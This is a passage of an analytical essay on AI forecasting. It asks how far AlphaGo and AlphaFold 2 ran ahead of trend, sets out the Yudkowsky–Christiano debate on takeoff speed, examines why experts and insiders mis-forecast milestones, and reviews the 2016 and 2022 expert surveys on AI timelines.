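DeepMind also tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. Its Elo rating rose from about 2200 on the weakest to well over 3000 on the strongest, which Brundage described as the difference between an amateur and a professional. With a gap of 800 points, the stronger version would win 99 games in 100. Brundage inferred that the size of a jump depends partly on when a project starts. The same methods would probably have failed if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years earlier, while starting 10 or 20 years later might have let faster hardware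 take the program from amateur to superhuman in one step.

However, these tests measured only how much AlphaGo gained from extra hardware. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster to see how much they would gain. He thought AlphaGo would probably still be better on equal hardware, but by much less than the published comparison implied.

DeepMind's team was also unusually large. Brundage estimated it at 15 to 20 people, based on a remark by Silver and the number of authors on the paper, while Facebook had one or two people working on Go. Even the core team of about a dozen that Hurley reports was several times as large as rival teams.

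Data mattered less than it first appeared to. Brundage said that nobody could tell how much AlphaGo depended on the human games it trained on until DeepMind trained a program without any. AlphaGo Zero turned out not to need them, but it needed a great deal of computing power instead. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that this cost about $10 million, including the experiments that led up to it.

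AlphaGo was also part of a wider change in how researchers used computers. According to OpenAI, most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs. The computing power in the largest training runs then grew about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Anyone who extrapolated from the record of Go programs running on a few PCs was assuming, perhaps without noticing, that Go programs wouldn't go through the same change.

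### Zen and darkforest

Other Go programs were improving quickly too. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, reportedly because it now used neural networks. Facebook's program, darkforest, combined a neural network with tree search and held a stable 5 dan rank, two or three grades above its level a few months earlier. Its developers, Tian and Zhu, said it would have beaten a version of Zen in a recent tournament if not for a glitch.

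These ranks make AlphaGo look less isolated. Amateur 7 dan is 2 to 2.7 stones below professional 9 dan. At the long-run pace of one stone a year, Zen would have closed that gap in 2018, so AlphaGo beat Lee about two years ahead of this trend. This is an optimistic estimate for Zen, which held the rank only briefly. If 7 dan on KGS was worth two grades less, as some players argued about Zen's earlier rank, Zen would have closed the gap in 2020.

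The rivals' progress isn't fully independent evidence either. DeepMind had published its early network in December 2014, and other programmers could learn from it. DeepMind's work may therefore have caused some of the improvement that makes AlphaGo look less exceptional.

Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early compared with the published results, but that it wasn't clear whether it broke a properly adjusted trend. Nobody had modelled such a trend carefully.

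### How many years ahead was AlphaGo?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, attempted the calculation in a September 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four to five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012. DeepMind equated a stone with 230 Elo points, and Christiano put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year.

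He was more interested in AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero, because AlphaGo was still improving rapidly when it played Lee. He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took five, so AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead of the trend.

The same method gives a figure for the version that beat Lee, which DeepMind rated 595 points above the October version. The table also shows results for a slower trend. If programs gained only one stone between 2012 and 2015, as their handicap games and ranks suggest, the old rate was about 77 points a year.

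| Version | Points above the best programs of 2012 | Years ahead, at 200 points a year | Years ahead, at 77 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 920–1,150 | 1–2 | 8–12 |
| Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 1,515–1,745 | 4–5 | 16–19 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3,200 | 11 | 37 |

At Christiano's rate, the program that beat Lee falls well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, and only AlphaGo Zero passes it. The largest departure from the trend would then have come after the Lee match, when few people still doubted that computers could beat the best players. At the slower rate, the program that beat Lee easily passes the threshold, and even the one that beat Fan Hui may pass it.

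Adjusting for hardware reduces all these figures. Christiano attributed about one stone of the October version's gain to the extra computing power it used during games. At his rate, a stone takes a little over a year, so subtracting it would put the October version almost on trend. One stone is also much less than the 800 points Brundage mentioned, but Brundage's range started from the weakest set-up DeepMind had tested, which may have been slower than the computers that rival programs used.

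For AlphaGo Zero, Christiano attributed at least two of the 11 years to hardware. He also thought games between versions of the program had exaggerated its rating. As he worked through the numbers, his estimate of its lead rose from five or six years to between seven and nine, and finally to about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5".

Yudkowsky distrusted the calculation because he suspected that somebody had looked back and found a measure, handicap stones, that made the jump look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he used dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points. But Yudkowsky was right that the measure mattered, since Christiano's estimate rose sharply when he worked directly in Elo. Yudkowsky also doubted that programs had really been 5 dan in 2012. If they were two stones weaker, AlphaGo's gain was 460 points larger,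 which adds 2.3 years at Christiano's rate.

### What AI Impacts measured

Go programs took more than thirty years to cross the range of human ability, but they progressed faster near the top. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017 and found that programs had overtaken human beginners by 1987 at the latest. Zen was only amateur 1 dan in 2009, so the climb from there to superhuman play took eight years. AlphaGo went from beating a professional 2 dan to beating Lee in five months.

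AI Impacts doesn't appear to have tested whether AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2 broke a trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, but neither Go nor protein structure is among the completed cases. However, its list of promising research projects, quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, describes a possible jump in Go ratings, "adjusted for hardware", as a particularly important case.

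AI Impacts found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends it finished studying. Its researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. They found none that large in image recognition, even from AlexNet, the 2012 neural network whose success led many researchers to take up deep learning. But they had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

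Chess is a better comparison for Go. Many people had worked on chess programs, and the Swedish Chess Computer Association had rated them for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that between 1984 and 2018 no jump equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Progress was regular except for a notable four-year jump in 2008. This supports the idea that progress is smoother where more people are competing, though the association's list may omit purpose-built machines such as Deep Blue.

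AI Impacts treats the question as open. Its researchers write in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that they have heard AlphaZero described as a discontinuity but haven't investigated the claim. A confirmed jump in recent AI progress would make them expect more jumps if people had already been trying to improve the same measure, a condition that is central to the argument about takeoff.

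### AlphaFold 2 on the same test

The AI Impacts method can also give a rough figure for AlphaFold 2. The median score on the free-modelling targets rose from 58.9 for the first AlphaFold in 2018 to 87 for AlphaFold 2 in 2020, a gain of 28 points in two years. AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast of 85 by 2022 implied about 6.5 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken a little over four years, so AlphaFold 2 was about two years ahead.

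But AlQuraishi's trend probably included the first AlphaFold, whose gain was about 1.8 times the average for the previous rounds. Dividing 6.5 by 1.8 gives an earlier rate of about 3.6 points a year. At that rate, the 28 points would have taken nearly eight years, which makes AlphaFold 2 about six years early. Including the flat decade before 2012 would make it many more years early.

On the recent trends, AlphaFold 2 was two to six years early, similar to the four to five years for the AlphaGo that beat Lee. The estimate for AlphaFold 2 is probably too low, because the last points are likely to be harder to gain as scores approach a ceiling, which would have slowed the old trend. AlQuraishi judged that the first AlphaFold, though impressive, had stayed within the usual bounds of academic progress, at an accelerated rate. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he called AlphaFold 2's result "very, very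 different".

Extra resources explain less of this jump than of the one in Go. All the groups had access to the same archive of about 140,000 known structures, according to TBPN Digest. Since AlphaFold 2 needed only 1% of them to beat its predecessor, it must have learned far more from each example. The other 99% may still have mattered, because beating the first AlphaFold is much easier than matching experiments, and the result doesn't show how much data matching them required.

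Computing power does not obviously explain AlphaFold's jump either. DeepMind said in November 2020 that it had trained the system for a few weeks on the equivalent of roughly 100 to 200 GPUs. AlphaGo had used 176 GPUs just to play Fan Hui, although chips had become much faster by 2020. The AlphaFold figure covers only the training of the finished system and leaves out two years of experiments, many of which failed. Those experiments may have given DeepMind a larger advantage than the final training run did.

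Of the differences in resources, staff size most plausibly explains AlphaFold's success. The AlphaFold team grew to about 20 people who could work on a single system, and few university groups could organise themselves that way. But the difference in staff was smaller than in Go, because DeepMind's rivals at CASP included large, long-established laboratories, whereas the Go program Zen had a lead programmer and one colleague. More people probably helped DeepMind find better methods, but a forecaster who knew the team's size in 2018 couldn't have calculated a median score of 92 from it.

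### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden progress

The dispute over takeoff predates both systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had. Christiano also expects fairly continuous progress. He predicts that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at roughly its usual rate until an AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to end the world.

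Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about what AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 implied for these predictions. Yudkowsky's main point was that a technology can have nearly all the parts of its successor but only a small fraction of its effect. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, he wrote, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Similarly, AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing experiments, but the first AlphaFold was not. An AI that was 95% of the way to improving itself without human help might therefore give very little warning of what the finished version would do.

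The history of Go only partly supports Yudkowsky. AlphaGo did combine known techniques, and its strength did rise abruptly. But he also said that AlphaGo's technical precursors wouldn't form a smooth line on a graph of Go-playing ability. Darkforest and the new Zen, which used similar methods, were stronger than the older programs and weaker than AlphaGo, though outsiders had only months or weeks to notice them.

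Christiano attributed AlphaGo to a shift in who produced the best results, from individual programmers to a large laboratory. A week later, in the conversation with Cotra, he said that DeepMind could make so much progress because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". He thought big jumps were rare and became "much much rarer as technologies become more important". He expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time it could transform the economy, so somebody would already have noticed any easy improvement.

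This account fits Go well. Before DeepMind and Facebook arrived, progress had depended on a few people with a few computers. Chess had more competition and had progressed more smoothly. Christiano didn't claim much credit for the fit, since he was explaining a result he already knew. He also complained that "DeepMind marketing can find an expert who makes a really bad forecast", and thought such forecasts shouldn't influence Yudkowsky so much. The forecasts from before 2016 support him on this, since Hsu and Bowling had given dates that turned out to be right.

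AlphaFold 2 is a harder case for Christiano. Dozens of groups had competed at CASP for a quarter of a century, and DeepMind still finished far ahead of them. Yudkowsky attributed this to DeepMind's unusual ability to combine many existing ideas into one complicated system. Jumper likewise credits many modest improvements rather than one discovery.

Whether protein structure was a neglected field depends on how broadly one defines the field. Jumper put the cost of determining one structure by experiment at about $100,000. At that price, the 140,000 structures in the archive would have cost $14 billion, so governments and companies clearly cared about the answers. But they spent that money on experiments, and far fewer people were trying to predict structures with a single neural network system. Christiano could reasonably call that part of the field thinly funded.

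Yudkowsky replied that the work that matters often gets little funding. Companies were spending billions on better software when AlphaGo appeared, but "no other medium-sized team of 15 people" with similar backing was trying to build a system like it. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was also a small project compared with total spending on transport. If the decisive AI prototype comes from an unfashionable part of the field, trillions of dollars spent elsewhere might not make progress smooth.

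This is a serious objection, but it also makes Yudkowsky's position hard to test, because after almost any jump someone can define the field narrowly enough to call it neglected or broadly enough to call it crowded. A fair test would have to define the field in advance.

Christiano's preferred measure was economic value. He said he would be surprised if a research project produced something worth much more than it had cost, unless someone had picked the example because it succeeded. He guessed that AlphaFold 2's value was "pretty small", but said he had no idea what it was good for. Jumper's explanation of why biotechnology shares barely moved gives the guess some support. Developing a drug costs about $1 billion, so saving $100,000 on one structure cuts the cost by only 0.01%. But share prices are a poor measure of AlphaFold 2's value to science, and better structures could be worth far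 more if they helped researchers choose drugs that succeed in trials.

The choice of measure also matters for nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky's other favourite example. AI Impacts found that the first ones were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but didn't clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives. Christiano thought nuclear weapons were the most sudden case that seemed plausible for AI, and pointed out that the United States had spent years and tens of billions of dollars developing them.

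Cotra thought Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about sudden technical progress than they seemed to. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had previously said AI might take a couple of years to go from subhuman to superhuman, if the process resembled the scaling up of AlphaGo, and that Christiano expected roughly the same. Yudkowsky had also said it might take two hours, which Christiano rejected. But Christiano agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI grew the way AlphaZero's ability at Go had.

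The central disagreement is therefore over whether AI research will look like Go in 2014, when a newcomer with more money could pull far ahead, or like chess, with many competitors making small gains. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 can't settle this, but they show that a laboratory can get several years ahead of a public trend, which counts against expecting smooth progress in every field. A lead of a few years is still very different from a takeoff lasting hours. The fastest takeoff scenarios depend on AI designing better versions of itself, which neither system did. AlphaGo improved by playing itself, but people designed its successors.

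The two cases also do little to show which man is the better forecaster. Yudkowsky acknowledged that both of them would usually predict the near future by extending existing trends. They struggled to find a question about the period before takeoff on which their views clearly differed, apart from a later pair of forecasts about the mathematics olympiad. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky was treating AlphaGo as a success for his own view without having predicted it.

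### Foreseeable, but still a surprise

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* lists as an open question whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind. Before the match in Seoul, AlphaGo was gaining about 120 points a month, seven times Christiano's rate for the field. But Silver's team used that rate to time the match, which they could hardly have done if AlphaGo had been improving in unpredictable leaps. The AlphaFold team's progress was less regular. In both cases, though, the team saw a series of intermediate versions as well as the few finished ones that the public saw.

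A jump can therefore be foreseeable to someone who knows what resources a project has and still surprise everyone else. Suppose a forecaster in 2014 thought that a program would beat the best Go players in 2024 if only small teams kept working on the problem, but in 2016 if a large company made a serious attempt. If the forecaster gave the company's involvement a 30% chance, 2024 would be the more likely date. When AlphaGo won in 2016, that forecast would look eight years too late, even though the forecaster had correctly understood how progress depended on resources.

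There were some public signs that the resources were changing. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the December paper showed that researchers there were working on Go. Brundage thought people should always have expected progress to beat the old trend if somebody committed much more effort, data and hardware. But outsiders didn't know how large the project had become, so a forecast that depended on its size was of limited use to them.

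Knowing about the resources would have helped less with AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi's forecast already allowed for DeepMind's arrival in the field, and the result still surprised him. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) chose AlphaFold 2 as a case study of AI's effects on science partly because its performance was "unanticipated". Even an outsider who knew about the team's end-to-end prototype would have had to guess how much further it could improve.

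## Why did so many experts miss, and were insiders better forecasters?

Levy, Coulom, AlQuraishi and Lee Sedol all underestimated DeepMind, but not all for the same reason. Experts may assume that their field's budget will stay the same, guess instead of extrapolating, or go along with the people around them. They may take the failure of their own methods as proof that a problem is hard. Or they may reason well but not have seen the unpublished results.

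### Budgets and methods

Levy wrote in HuffPost that his forecast was wrong because he hadn't allowed for Hassabis deciding to take on Go. But his argument for 2035 rested on strong players being unable to explain their knowledge to programmers. A team with more resources would have had the same difficulty unless it also changed the method, as DeepMind did.

The budget explanation fits Coulom better. He had seen Crazy Stone need the same four-stone handicap two years in a row, and he was probably right that teams of one or two people would take a long time to close the gap. The game-AI experts Champandard described expected faster progress if a company like Google made a concerted effort, so specialists could evidently account for funding when they considered it.

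AlQuraishi did think about it, but his forecast was still wrong. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* he contrasted Go, which only a handful of researchers had worked on, with protein structure prediction, which had dozens of academic groups and perhaps a few hundred researchers. DeepMind beat them with about ten people. He partly blamed secrecy. Groups kept their discoveries to themselves until each CASP was over, so the field pooled its knowledge only once every two years, while DeepMind's researchers could presumably share results all the time. Yet he based his own forecast on the field's pace and allowed "two CASPs, i.e. four years", when DeepMind needed only one CASP.

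Experience with his own methods may also have made him cautious. His program had done badly in 2018, and he thought the highest accuracy might require simulating physics. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he concedes that the problem turned out to be easier in some ways than people had expected. He also explains that he couldn't have predicted the timing well because he thinks structure prediction was a scientific problem until AlphaFold 2, rather than an engineering problem where competent experts know which pieces they need. Nobody knew the route, so a solution could have taken a year or a century.

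Attachment to a familiar method doesn't always make people pessimistic. Hsu's confidence in intensive search was misplaced, but it led him to predict the right date.

### Guesses, trends and bad luck

Brundage argued in 2016 that forecasts from explicit models generally beat intuitive ones. The Go forecasts give his claim some support, since Yamashita's extrapolation was off by one year and Hut's guess by at least 81 years. Hut is an astrophysicist, and Armstrong and Sotala warn in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) that eminent physicists and mathematicians are generally no better than anyone else at predicting AI.

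But extrapolation worked for Yamashita partly because of when he did it. If he had used the pace of 2012 to 2015, he would have predicted a date around 2027. Bostrom and AlQuraishi also extrapolated, and both predicted dates that were too late.

Levy's record shows how a good forecaster can go wrong. In 1968 he bet £500, more than half a year's salary, that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years. He won that bet and another covering the next five years, then correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 1997. He was also right that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. But most of these successes came in chess, where programs improved fairly steadily for decades, so forecasting their progress gave him no practice at predicting a change of method.

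Some forecasters may have missed without making a mistake. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening in any year, regardless of how long people have waited. The average wait is ten years, so a perfectly informed forecaster will say "ten years" every year, including the year it happens. But the chance that it happens within two years is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so about one in five of these forecasts will look far too pessimistic by then. Even a breakthrough with a 1% chance each year, and so an average wait of a century, has a 17% chance of happening within 19 years, the time between Hut's forecast and the match in Seoul.

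A forecaster can't use this excuse once the odds have visibly risen. By early 2015 anyone could read about DeepMind's first Go network, so a forecast of ten years needed a better defence than the same forecast made a year earlier.

### The mood of the room

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described a conference panel at which most of the famous AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One said that programs wouldn't reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50 to 60%, and within months somebody reached about 70%.

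Yudkowsky concluded that the panel was expressing a socially acceptable attitude with no model of progress behind it. His anecdote is weak evidence for this, since careful people also hesitate before making a precise forecast. Still, other people can clearly affect how someone reacts to a warning. In a 1968 experiment he cites, the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

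The show of hands in 2012 fits this explanation best, given the laughter and Thompson's warning about over-optimistic forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that researchers remembered the failure of early AI forecasts and had learned by the mid-1970s to guard against overconfidence. Some may have become too cautious as a result.

AlQuraishi thought his colleagues had left the 2018 conference too optimistic, and his forecast would probably have been better if he had agreed with them. Their mood therefore can't explain why he was wrong.

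### Which explanation fits whom?

Missing information best explains the last forecasts before the Seoul match. Lee Sedol and the other professionals had studied the October version of AlphaGo, but Lee played the much stronger March version. AlQuraishi likewise didn't know about DeepMind's end-to-end prototype. Missing information explains the earlier Go forecasts less well. Hut made his in 1997, long before DeepMind existed, and when Coulom spoke in 2014, the AlphaGo team was still finding out what its first networks could do.

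| Forecaster | Most likely cause of the miss | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | Intuition about someone else's field | Bad luck |
| Levy, from the 1990s | Assuming that experts had to explain their knowledge | Not expecting DeepMind to try |
| Audience at the Turing centenary, 2012 | Mood of the room | Ambiguous question |
| Coulom, 2014 | Assuming small teams and a stalled method | Bad luck |
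| Lee Sedol, 2016 | No access to the newer program | Expecting it to improve at a human pace |
| AlQuraishi, 2018 | Expecting new ideas at the field's pace | No access to the prototype |

These are judgements about people's reasoning from a few published remarks, and Coulom in particular said very little about how he reached his date.

### Do breakthroughs look distant to the people making them?

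In his essay, Yudkowsky also argues more generally that key technologies often seem decades away only a few years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people who are about to build them. Someone who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and would feel the same if the solution were two years away. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know. To everyone else, more of the problem looks unsolved, so they will overestimate the wait unless they correct for this.

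His first example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in 1903. The quotation is genuine, but its wording varies. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* takes the fifty-year figure from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in 1908. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* gives another account, in which Wilbur recalled predicting that people would fly, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years.

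All three versions date from after the brothers succeeded, so we can't know Wilbur's exact forecast. They agree that he was very pessimistic, and like AlQuraishi's remembered forecast, the story is unflattering to the person telling it. Wilbur had some of the best evidence in the world. The brothers had just broken the distance record for gliding, but their glider produced too little lift, and he considered the experiments a failure. He knew something was wrong with their calculations, but he didn't know how soon they would fix it.

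Yudkowsky's second example is Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Fermi oversaw the first such reaction in December 1942. When the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep the idea secret, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, and Fermi said there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%, that splitting uranium released neutrons and could lead to a chain reaction. Rabi replied that 10% wasn't remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard recounts the exchange in his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*.

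Fermi gave his 10% estimate before anyone in New York had looked for the neutrons. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn found them in an afternoon, and Fermi's own experiment soon found them too. Within months Fermi was working with Szilard on a system of uranium and water that they believed would sustain a reaction. His doubt therefore lasted only weeks, until quick experiments tested it. Yudkowsky also thinks Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits he has lost the citation.

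Szilard himself is a better example for Yudkowsky, because he had believed in the chain reaction longest and still gave up on it. He thought of it in 1933 and applied for a patent, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. In early January he learned that German chemists had split uranium, which made a chain reaction possible, and on 26 January he sent a telegram to cancel his letter.

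AlphaGo and AlphaFold give this argument mixed support. Jumper remembers panic in the first months after the team started again, less than two years before CASP14, and Tunyasuvunakool distrusted the best results she had ever seen. But there is no record of anyone on either team saying success was decades away, and Silver recalls being convinced early. His team had also estimated when AlphaGo would overtake the best human, something Wilbur couldn't have done for powered flight.

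But Yudkowsky's claim was more limited than his examples suggest. He allowed that people with access to the leading project might predict a year or two ahead, and that Fermi had no doubts three months before his reactor worked. Both DeepMind teams fit this account. Hsu and Bowling fit it less well, because they got Go about right without any access. Yudkowsky's answer is that such people exist but nobody knows beforehand whom to listen to. That may be true, but it makes his argument hard to refute with examples of accurate outsiders.

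### Insiders who expected too much

Even if DeepMind's teams saw success coming a few months ahead, that is weak evidence that insiders' forecasts can be trusted, because teams that were equally confident and failed rarely become the subject of books or documentaries.

Insiders also gain from optimism, which helps them attract money, staff and attention. This incentive doesn't always shape their public forecasts. Hassabis publicly gave AlphaGo an even chance of beating Lee, although Silver privately expected it to win 4–1. But a laboratory loses little by promising a product in five years, because few people will check whether it delivered.

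Hassabis made a forecast of this kind on the morning after AlphaGo's first win. He told Byford that learning systems would make phone assistants noticeably better in two to three years, subtly at first, with "a big step change" in four to five years or more. Google stood to gain if he was right, and he described assistants as central to the company's future.

The modest part of the forecast came true in October 2017, when Google Assistant began using WaveNet, a DeepMind program that had learned to produce more natural speech. The big step took longer. In March 2021, five years after the interview, phone assistants still mostly set timers, sent messages and answered simple questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and an iPhone app for it in May 2023, and Google let Android users replace Assistant with its own Gemini in February 2024. Measured against the five-year date, Hassabis's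 forecast was about two to three years too early. If "or more" covers any later date, nobody can score that part of the forecast.

He was right that assistants would have to learn instead of following scripts, and his error was much smaller than Coulom's. But this forecast was less accurate than the one he made in the same interview about AlphaGo Zero, an experiment his own team was about to run. He also told Byford that DeepMind's projects tended to last two to three years, so he may have had some idea of what would reach phones in that time and much less of what would follow.

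Earlier insiders missed by decades. In a 1957 talk, published the next year, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years after that deadline. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their reasons. They had helped write a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, another program played a fair game of draughts, and several others could play rudimentary chess. They admitted that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. Simon and Newell concluded from a method's early successes that chess was easy, much as Levy had judged Go hard because of a method's limits.

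Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrongly predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation." A generation of 25 to 30 years would have ended between 1992 and 1997. Even at Go, a single narrow test, the best programs in 1997 were still weaker than an amateur 1 dan.

Muehlhauser traced this forecast to a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers complained that the article had invented quotations, so the forecast shouldn't count against him. Checking the source matters because critics also repeat bad evidence.

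Knowing the field doesn't seem to have helped much in forecasting distant milestones. Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities and couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. Both groups most often chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead.

### True and false alarms

We need to know how often insiders' confidence turns out to be justified. The cases in this section fall into four groups.

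| | It happened within a few years | It happened much later or never |
|---|---|---|
| **Insiders were confident** | AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 | Simon and Newell on chess, Minsky on AI, Fermi and Szilard on uranium and water |
| **Insiders were doubtful** | Wilbur Wright on flight, Fermi's first view of chain reactions | Many abandoned projects, most of which nobody recorded |

Only the first row is relevant to how far to trust a confident insider. Two of its five cases were true alarms, but these are famous examples, not a complete list, so 40% isn't an estimate of how often insiders are right. We can't work out their reliability from the successes alone, because it also depends on the number of false alarms. If AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 were the only successes on a complete list, insiders' reliability would be 100% with no false alarms, 50% with two and 10% with eighteen.

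Even two cases chosen at random would show very little about how well insiders forecast. Insiders who were right only half the time would get both cases right in a quarter of such samples, and insiders who were right 22% of the time would do so in about 5%. People study AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 because they worked, so the two are not even a random sample.

Among the cases in the first row, DeepMind's teams had working programs and test results, while Simon, Newell and Minsky were predicting what a whole field would achieve over a decade or more. Confidence based on tests probably deserves more trust, but the example of uranium and water shows that tests can mislead. Fermi, Szilard and their colleague Herbert Anderson had measured more neutrons coming out of the uranium than it absorbed, and inferred that the system would sustain a chain reaction. They believed this until George Placzek, a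 physicist from Cornell, visited and pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that the uranium would absorb more if they used less water.

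## Do later forecasts show the same gap between insiders and outsiders?

Two famous successes can't show how reliable any group of forecasters is. Surveys and tournaments are better evidence because the organisers fix the questions in advance and keep every answer. But most participants were outsiders, so we know much more about how accurate outside experts' forecasts were than about how accurate those of laboratory staff were.

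### What 352 researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, starting less than two months after the match in Seoul, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Most of the 352 who answered worked in universities (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Respondents estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, but each saw only a random selection, so some milestones had as few as 24 answers.

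Grace and her colleagues asked for these dates in two ways. Some people gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two sets of answers should have agreed, but they didn't. For human-level AI, the expected wait was roughly 30% shorter when people gave years. Nobody knew which version was more accurate, so the researchers combined the two sets.

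AlphaGo had just beaten Lee, so the survey asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had probably played 100 million against itself.

Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the forecasts in 2023. His dates seem to come only from the people who were asked for a year, and some of those dates differ a lot from the combined ones.

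| Milestone | Year reached, by Alexander's grading | Forecast in Alexander's review | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | 2024 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2022 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Write a good history essay for high school | 2023 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after a human number of games | Not by 2023 | 2024–25 | About 2034 |

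Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the researchers expected and six that came later, and called the survey as a whole "just right". Judged by the combined dates, though, the researchers were somewhat too pessimistic. Of ten milestones he counted as reached, nine came before the combined date and one came in the expected year. At least three others were overdue, including laundry and the video game Angry Birds.

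Grading the forecasts in 2023 also made the researchers look more pessimistic than they were, because a milestone forecast for 2026 could already have come early but couldn't yet be late. Some of the overdue milestones may not have been misses either. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a later round counted a task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, Angry Birds may have been feasible for years without any laboratory caring enough to try.

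The wording of the questions mattered most for human-level AI. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead, they said 2138. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, yet the researchers put the second date 77 years later. Alexander thinks many of them had never considered the question before and made up an answer on the spot.

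The researchers' answers also varied with where they had studied. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. If the forecasts had depended mainly on technical knowledge, we would expect seniority and citations to matter more than where people had studied.

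### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time, by Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected, and none came on time or later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did.

Some of the nine milestones had already happened. A poker program had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the question as asking for something harder. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

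Alexander suspects that researchers name a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If people always say that a fairly hard task is six years away, and it happens in 2023, that answer will look prescient in a 2016 survey and foolish in a 2022 one. He tested this by checking how far each forecast date moved between the two surveys. The median shift would have been zero years if researchers had kept to their original dates, and six if they had always named the same wait. It was three. The 2016 survey's apparent success may therefore have been partly luck, because the usual answer happened to be about right for the next few years.

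Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI barely changed until ChatGPT appeared. The 2016 survey gave a date of 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which describes a separate survey from late 2019, gives 2060, although researchers had by then brought forward their dates for several smaller milestones. The 2022 survey also gave 2060. One year later, after ChatGPT's release, the 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast.

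### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

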